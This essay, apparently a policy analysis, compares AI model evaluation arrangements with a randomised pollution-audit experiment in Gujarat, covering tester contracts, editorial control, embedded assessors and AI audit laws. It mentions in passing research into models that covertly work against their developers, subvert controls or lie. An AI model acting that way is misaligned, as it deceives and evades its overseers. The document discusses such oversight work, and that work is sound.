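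Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put a random half under new rules. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit. An independent technical agency returned unannounced to repeat some of the readings, and auditors knew that each had a 20 percent chance of a re-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

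The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the agency re-checked a random sample of them too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with its own.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just under it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people.

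The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

The researchers introduced the experiment's changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

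Hired AI testing lacks nearly all the features of the new system.

| Gujarat's new system | Hired AI testing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | The developer chooses the testers and sometimes approves individual staff |
| A central fund paid a fixed fee | The developer pays, or the tester uses its own money |
| An agency repeated a random sample of readings without warning | Several testers may examine the same model, but the developer arranges it |
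| Accurate auditors earned more in the second year | OpenAI's published terms don't link pay to accuracy |
| A regulator received every report and could penalise the plant | The developer receives the report and decides what to do about it |

Copying the system for AI would be difficult. An agency can measure the same chimney again, but two honest AI testers may get different results because one used a better setup. That makes it harder to decide who deserves the accuracy bonus. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, but a developer that disliked its assigned tester could do without one.

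The 29 percent figure also doesn't measure how often AI testers mislead the public. METR and Apollo Research are very different from auditors who sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements. The more relevant finding for AI is that the same auditors became more honest when the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. Years of limits and threatened penalties had failed to achieve this.

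### What testers sign

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One allowed a tester to use its own work for research and publication if the use was noncommercial, disclosed no confidential information and had OpenAI's written approval in advance. The excerpts defined confidential information to include everything an unreleased model produced, the tester's work product and the terms of the agreement, so a tester bound by all these terms would have needed permission to tell readers what it had agreed to.

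Another excerpt was less restrictive. It let researchers publish, without asking for approval, non-commercial findings about a model version that OpenAI had already released to the public. Information other than trade secrets stopped being confidential after two years, but by then a model can be obsolete, so a tester who found a problem in an unreleased model might have to wait too long for the finding to be useful. The excerpts come from several agreements, and there may be no tester who signed all of them.

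OpenAI said that it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Testers make mistakes, so it makes sense to let the developer point them out, but OpenAI could comment on a draft without having the power to block it.

OpenAI offers its testers payment, which may be money or help with the cost of using its models. METR reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. Because a developer can have a say in the text without paying for the review, readers need to know about both payment and editing rights.

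### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic, by contrast, chose to fund its first embedded evaluator directly. In September 2026 it named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to the role, citing the work's "importance and urgency" as the reason for paying for it. CNBC reported that Anthropic acknowledged there was no settled way to pay for independent evaluation and said it would prefer pooled or government money in the long term.

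Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, so a harsh report could cost Accenture more than its evaluation fee. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence is critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. He is right, but the joint business makes that trust harder to earn.

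That same September, a group of evaluators published a letter with minimum conditions for this kind of work. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide reports that it also opposes letting embedded evaluators have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would seem to break that rule under most readings of "significant".

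Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a start-up could. But a consultant whose colleagues work in the joint group may still hesitate to write something that damages that group.

Disclosure would at least let readers judge such ties. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a standard, AEF-1, that evaluators can use to document the conditions they worked under. But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. The regulator in Gujarat already knew that plants hired their own auditors, so disclosure would have given it no new information.

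### The argument over editorial control

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". It then published seven principles for outside assessments. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these include giving the developer time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding about a model's behaviour that buyers would want to know before the launch.

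However, two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on from that demand.

Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

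Anthropic's distinction is understandable, since a new firm may not know what is sensitive. But it means that a tester must build a good relationship with the company it is judging before it gets editorial freedom. A new firm that wants this freedom therefore has a reason to keep its early reports polite. Anthropic will pay Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, and will also have to approve Faculty's reports if it counts the firm as new.

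OpenAI's description doesn't match one of its recent arrangements. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. According to CNA, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said some previous evaluations did not have this restriction and that they expected more transparency in future.

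METR's risk assessment at four developers that spring also involved redaction. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, though a change of emphasis can matter a lot to a reader who only skims the report.

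The companies' main worry is that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information a reader needs to judge a model's risk. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company removed a passage to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment, and the company may have had both reasons.

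### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees the week before. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

Both accounts could be true. If the two gave evaluators information that OpenAI considers confidential, OpenAI could call this a breach of its policies, while the two could call it help with a safety assessment. The fairer description depends on what they shared, if anything.

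The dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to testers, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He has an obvious grievance, and OpenAI disputed his characterisation. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety efforts.

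### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded assessors. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also covers disputes, disclosure of conflicts, cool-off periods and publication. California sued OpenAI the same day, but Transluce dates its own announcement to 13 November, so the agreements can't simply have been a response to the lawsuit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord that its executives had signed in September.

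| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | The first phase covers only that one run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
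| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the terms of its work with OpenAI in some detail. Under these terms, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, or those of their successors. Apollo wants to know whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

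OpenAI will share code, datasets, training results and intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, poses a security risk or would reveal intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable. Apollo may find it hard to check that OpenAI keeps this promise, because it would need to know what was in a withheld file to judge why OpenAI withheld it.

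OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore couldn't discuss a concern with Apollo without OpenAI knowing, weeks after colleagues had lost their jobs in a dispute over contact with evaluators.

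Apollo will write two reports, one on training and one on its other three questions. OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though again not just because a finding is unfavourable. Under a further rule quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

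Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the tool's logs, it can report the gap. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Apollo calls this right to describe its working conditions "meta-transparency". It is a clear improvement on the 2025 excerpts, which made an agreement's terms confidential. A reader who learns that OpenAI withheld important evidence can trust a reassuring conclusion less. But the reader still won't know whether the missing evidence was alarming, and neither will Apollo if OpenAI never shared it.

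Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published more of its terms than most testers do. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for conflicts is sensible, but it is odd for the company under assessment to do it, since OpenAI might treat a researcher's past criticism of the company as a conflict.

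Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models, so the report will leave out some of the results the public most needs. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also use AEF-1 to document its working conditions, and list any further access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

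METR can set its own priorities within the training run it will study. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than one METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it has a conflict of its own.)

Goodfire is the least like an outside check. It develops tools for examining how models work internally, and OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its shareholders may still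 have reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer.

### How this compares with Altman's pledge

In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees matter to an assessment because "they tell you what you're missing". She added that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

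OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Ahmad's description may be accurate, but Altman promised something broader. OpenAI employees can't see everything either, and an outsider doesn't need every file to test a narrow claim. But an employee can usually ask a colleague an unplanned question, and may learn from the answer that the plan was wrong. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI first has to approve the employee Apollo wants to question. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary agreements and calls the four assessors good choices, but says the access falls short of the pledge,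 which seems a fair verdict. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to employee-level access.

Assessors who want more access have to persuade OpenAI to give it. Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it belongs to the board of the foundation behind the company. If the committee sides with OpenAI, Transluce can publish that OpenAI refused, but it has no outside body to appeal to.

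## Laws and proposals that take the choice of tester away from the developer

Lawmakers could settle who picks the tester, who pays, what the tester can see and who decides on publication, all of which OpenAI and its assessors had to negotiate. So far they have mostly left the choice to the developer. The European Union, Illinois and California have adopted rules on outside testing or auditing, but in all three the developer still hires the outsider.

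Some laws and proposals require a test of what a model can do, while others require an audit of whether the developer followed certain rules, which may include rules it wrote itself. Suppose a developer's safety policy promises to try every new model on ten old hacking puzzles. An auditor could pass the company after confirming that staff ran the ten puzzles and recorded the scores correctly, even though a tester who wrote harder puzzles might have discovered that the model can break into a bank's computers.

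The table compares the adopted rules with the White House accord of September 2026, a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER AI Act, and five other ways to arrange outside testing.

| Arrangement | Who picks the tester? | Who pays? | What access is guaranteed? | Who decides on publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: tests before release | Developer | Not specified | Adequate access, information and time | Not specified; results go to the EU's AI Office |
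| EU code: tests after release | Developer, using published criteria | Not specified, but access is free | The strongest public version and one with the fewest protections | Evaluator, usually after a delay of up to 30 business days |
| Illinois SB 315: yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Developer must publish the report, with redactions |
| California SB 813: voluntary audit | Developer | Developer may pay | None | No rule on audit results |
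| White House accord | Developer | No binding rule | None that is binding | No binding rule |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer | None unless it becomes law | Auditor would report to federal overseers |
| Required insurance | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Whatever the insurer demands | Insurer and developer |
| Pooled fund | Fund | Developers jointly | Depends on developers' consent | Depends on the fund's rules |
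| Assignment by a public body | Public body | Developers or taxpayers | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreements at present | Government and developer, by agreement |
| Protection for uninvited researchers | Researcher | Researcher or donors | The public product | Researcher |

### The EU code and its exceptions

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to requiring developers to have outsiders test their models. The chapter is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and covers the most advanced models. Developers don't have to sign the code, but regulators will assume that those that follow it comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign.

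A developer that signs the code commits to having qualified independent evaluators test its model for serious risks, in addition to its own tests. Under the code, 20 business days is an appropriate period for most tests, whereas Anthropic gave two outside testers less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer also promises not to store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to pass the same test.

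The developer can skip outside tests if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick tests of ability, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also see no new way for the model to cause serious harm. This exception avoids retesting trivial updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself. If each update served as the reference for the next, many small gains could in principle add up to a large gain that no outsider had tested.

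The other exception applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. However, the appendix sets no minimum pay or publication rights for evaluators, so a developer that offered poor terms might attract nobody and then proceed without an outside evaluator.

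NPR's statement that the EU only recommends outside evaluation is fair, because a developer can refuse to sign and instead prove in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois has created a binding duty to audit rather than to test. The state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York have similar safety laws without the audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year if it trains models using more than a set amount of computing power and, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

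Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and reported on its models as required. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the developer chooses the thresholds. An auditor could have asked Google for the further evaluations it said it had done on Deep Think, but would have had little basis for objecting to xAI's rule that a model may lie up to half the time, as long as xAI followed it.

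The act does limit the developer's influence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act, but can require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would disqualify it from auditing Anthropic.

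Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and certain other material, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state also gets the redacted copy, but the audit provisions give it no clear right to the unredacted report, whereas in Gujarat the regulator received every report.

Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is less than 0.6 percent of annual revenue, so the fine alone may not deter anyone. The embarrassment of being caught without an audit would probably be a stronger deterrent.

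The act also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. If a chatbot gives bad advice about asthma in thousands of separate conversations, auditors don't have to consider it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, criticise American laws and bills for concentrating on disasters and neglecting common harms. They work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would probably gain from wider duties, but their criticism is consistent with what doctors have found.

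### California, the White House accord and the FRONTIER AI Act

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in judging the risks of AI. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these auditors charge market rates to the companies they assess and makes clear that no developer has to hire one. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

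An earlier draft offered developers a bigger reward for hiring these auditors. If an auditor had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) has the drafts). Legislators dropped this presumption, and in the final version an audit is relevant in court but doesn't decide the case. This is probably an improvement, because the presumption would have given developers even more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

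The White House accord is voluntary, and its pledge to work with an outside "auditor or evaluator" would let a company comply by paying for an audit of its paperwork without letting anyone test a model. OpenAI linked its November assessments to the accord but negotiated their scope itself.

The FRONTIER AI Act would go further than any of these American measures. Members of both parties introduced it in the House in July 2026, and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced. It would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce, which would verify that the developers were reducing catastrophic risks. Like the Illinois law, the bill mainly concerns how a developer manages risk. If it passes, developers might be able to comply with it instead of the Illinois law, which accepts federal rules that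 are at least substantially equivalent, including on audits.

### Why a licence doesn't stop referee-shopping

The FRONTIER AI Act builds on an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". The government sets a level of safety and licenses private organisations, which compete to check whether developers reach it. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than its developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers could update their methods faster, and competition would give them a reason to improve.

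AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. These verifiers would then be competing for developers' business. A licence can exclude incompetent firms, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five testing firms would catch a serious flaw 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of the time. The government licenses only firms that would catch it at least 60 percent of the time, which removes the worst one. If it assigned the other four to developers at random, they would catch the flaw 75 percent of the time on average. If developers chose, they might all hire the 60 percent firm, and the stricter firms would have to relax their standards or lose business.

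The government could raise the minimum, but first it would have to know how often each firm misses flaws. To find out, it would need to repeat some of the tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did. The threat of decertification alone hadn't kept auditors there honest.

Competition between verifiers could work better if someone other than the developer rewarded strict ones. For example, a Californian court could give little weight to an audit by a firm known for passing everyone, and a hospital might refuse to buy a model without a certificate it trusted. But courts and hospitals would need to know which firms were strict, and few could judge this from a redacted report.

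### What an insurer would need to know

A proposal in AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would judge the risk with their own money at stake. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay if its leniency led to a disaster. Germany has a precedent for this. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, according to Tech Policy Press. The association was the beginning of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices.

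An insurer sets its price by estimating how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. Car insurers can estimate both from millions of accidents, but nobody has such a record for AI disasters. Suppose ten developers each operate for five years without causing a billion-dollar disaster. By the rule of three, after those 50 years of combined experience the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent a year. At that rate, an insurer should expect to lose $60 million a year on each developer. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, it should expect to lose only $1 million. The record is consistent with both rates, and the insurer might learn very little from it about next year's model.

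Good safety tests could narrow that range, so an insurer would need much of the access that outside testers have struggled to get. It would also need settled liability law, because it pays only for harm that a court holds the developer liable for. If courts accept OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product, for example, an insurer would have less to lose from a dangerous model and less reason to inspect it.

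The hardest problem is that a flaw in one AI model could harm millions of users at once, whereas one boiler explosion didn't cause others. Tech Policy Press cites the global nature of AI risks as a reason the insurance model is difficult to apply. Insurers normally limit what they will pay, and an insurer with a $1 billion limit loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. Insurance therefore seems better suited to smaller, more frequent harms, such as bad medical or legal advice, where claims would at least produce some data.

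### A shared fund or a public body

Developers could also pay into a shared fund, whose managers would choose and pay the assessors. In a plan published by Tech Policy Press, each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund and regularly rotate assessors between companies. An assessor that wrote a harsh report would no longer lose that company's business, because the company wouldn't choose its own assessor.

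But the companies could stop paying if they disliked the results, and the fund couldn't force them to let an assessor in. The plan would also rely on the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to bring the founders together and provide the initial funding. A compulsory fee would make the fund much more independent. Illinois already allows its agency to charge large developers for the cost of running SB 315, so a legislature could extend such a fee to cover the auditors.

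A public body could instead assign the testers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It would have to know who is competent to test for each risk, because a random draw across all fields might assign a virologist to test a system's hacking abilities. Its staff could also favour testers who share their politics, or come under pressure from the companies. Drawing testers at random from a published list of qualified testers for each field would limit favouritism and pressure, but only if each list had enough names.

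Someone has to settle disputes between developers and testers, whoever picks the testers. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that could make a binding decision when a company refused to share information. Transluce can already tell readers that OpenAI refused a request, but an arbitrator could overrule the refusal. A separate panel of verifiers, paid from a shared fund, would review contested findings. Under the proposal, assessors could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding documents.

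### Government institutes and uninvited researchers

Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, and they may be able to use classified information about weapons. They can also hire good people if they pay enough. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter say in a statement published with it that the UK's AI Security Institute recruited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching candidates directly and paying far more than governments usually do. The experts want the EU's AI Office to copy this and expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

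A government has its own interests, though. It may want its country's companies to beat foreign rivals, or want to use their models in its armed forces, and either could make it reluctant to publish a damaging result. Its institute may also lack the access it needs, as the UK institute did when it could not properly test the final protections on GPT-5.5.

Uninvited researchers avoid most of these conflicts because nobody hires them. They mainly need protection from lawsuits and blocked accounts. Developers that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing released models or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, create a serious danger to the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. The developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in rare cases, such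 as when publishing a finding would materially increase the danger.

But the developer sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so someone it rejects may not be able to rely on the promise. A law could protect anyone who tests in good faith. However, a researcher looking for a way around a model's refusals behaves much like a person who wants to build a weapon, and the company may not be able to tell them apart until the researcher publishes. Researchers could register in advance, but someone would then have to decide whom to accept. Even with broad legal protection, researchers could still test only public products, often too late to prevent a release.

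### Too few testers and too little money

All of these arrangements need people who can test advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues cite research which found that the pool of such people is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers already hire. Many of these people know one another and have similar ideas about which risks matter. A fund or public body that chose from this pool could end the developer's control over hiring and still get testers who all overlook the same problem.

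Some assessors also own shares in AI companies. Tech Policy Press points out that people who leave an AI company often can't sell their shares for some time. A former OpenAI employee who holds shares might therefore be lenient towards OpenAI or harsh towards its competitor Anthropic. Banning all shareholders from testing would exclude some of the most skilled people. Illinois requires the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but bars an auditing firm only if the firm and the developer have a financial interest in each other.

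Audits will probably be easier to staff than tests. An accounting firm can hire a few AI specialists and have its ordinary staff check records and interview managers, but ordinary staff can't find out whether a model could help someone make a virus. Training more testers would help. Kalkar and colleagues suggest certificates and regular tests of skill, like those that forensic laboratories use.

Outside testers are also short of money, even METR, the best-known evaluator. In 2025, Tech Policy Press put the capital spending of the top AI companies at between $19 billion and $100 billion each. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, less than 0.4 percent of the lowest figure. The comparison is imperfect because companies use little of their capital spending for safety tests. But testers need computing power too, and a developer can usually outbid them for staff.

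A shortage of testers could also weaken the EU's rules. If qualified evaluators are too busy to answer a developer's public call, the code's exception lets the developer release the model without them.
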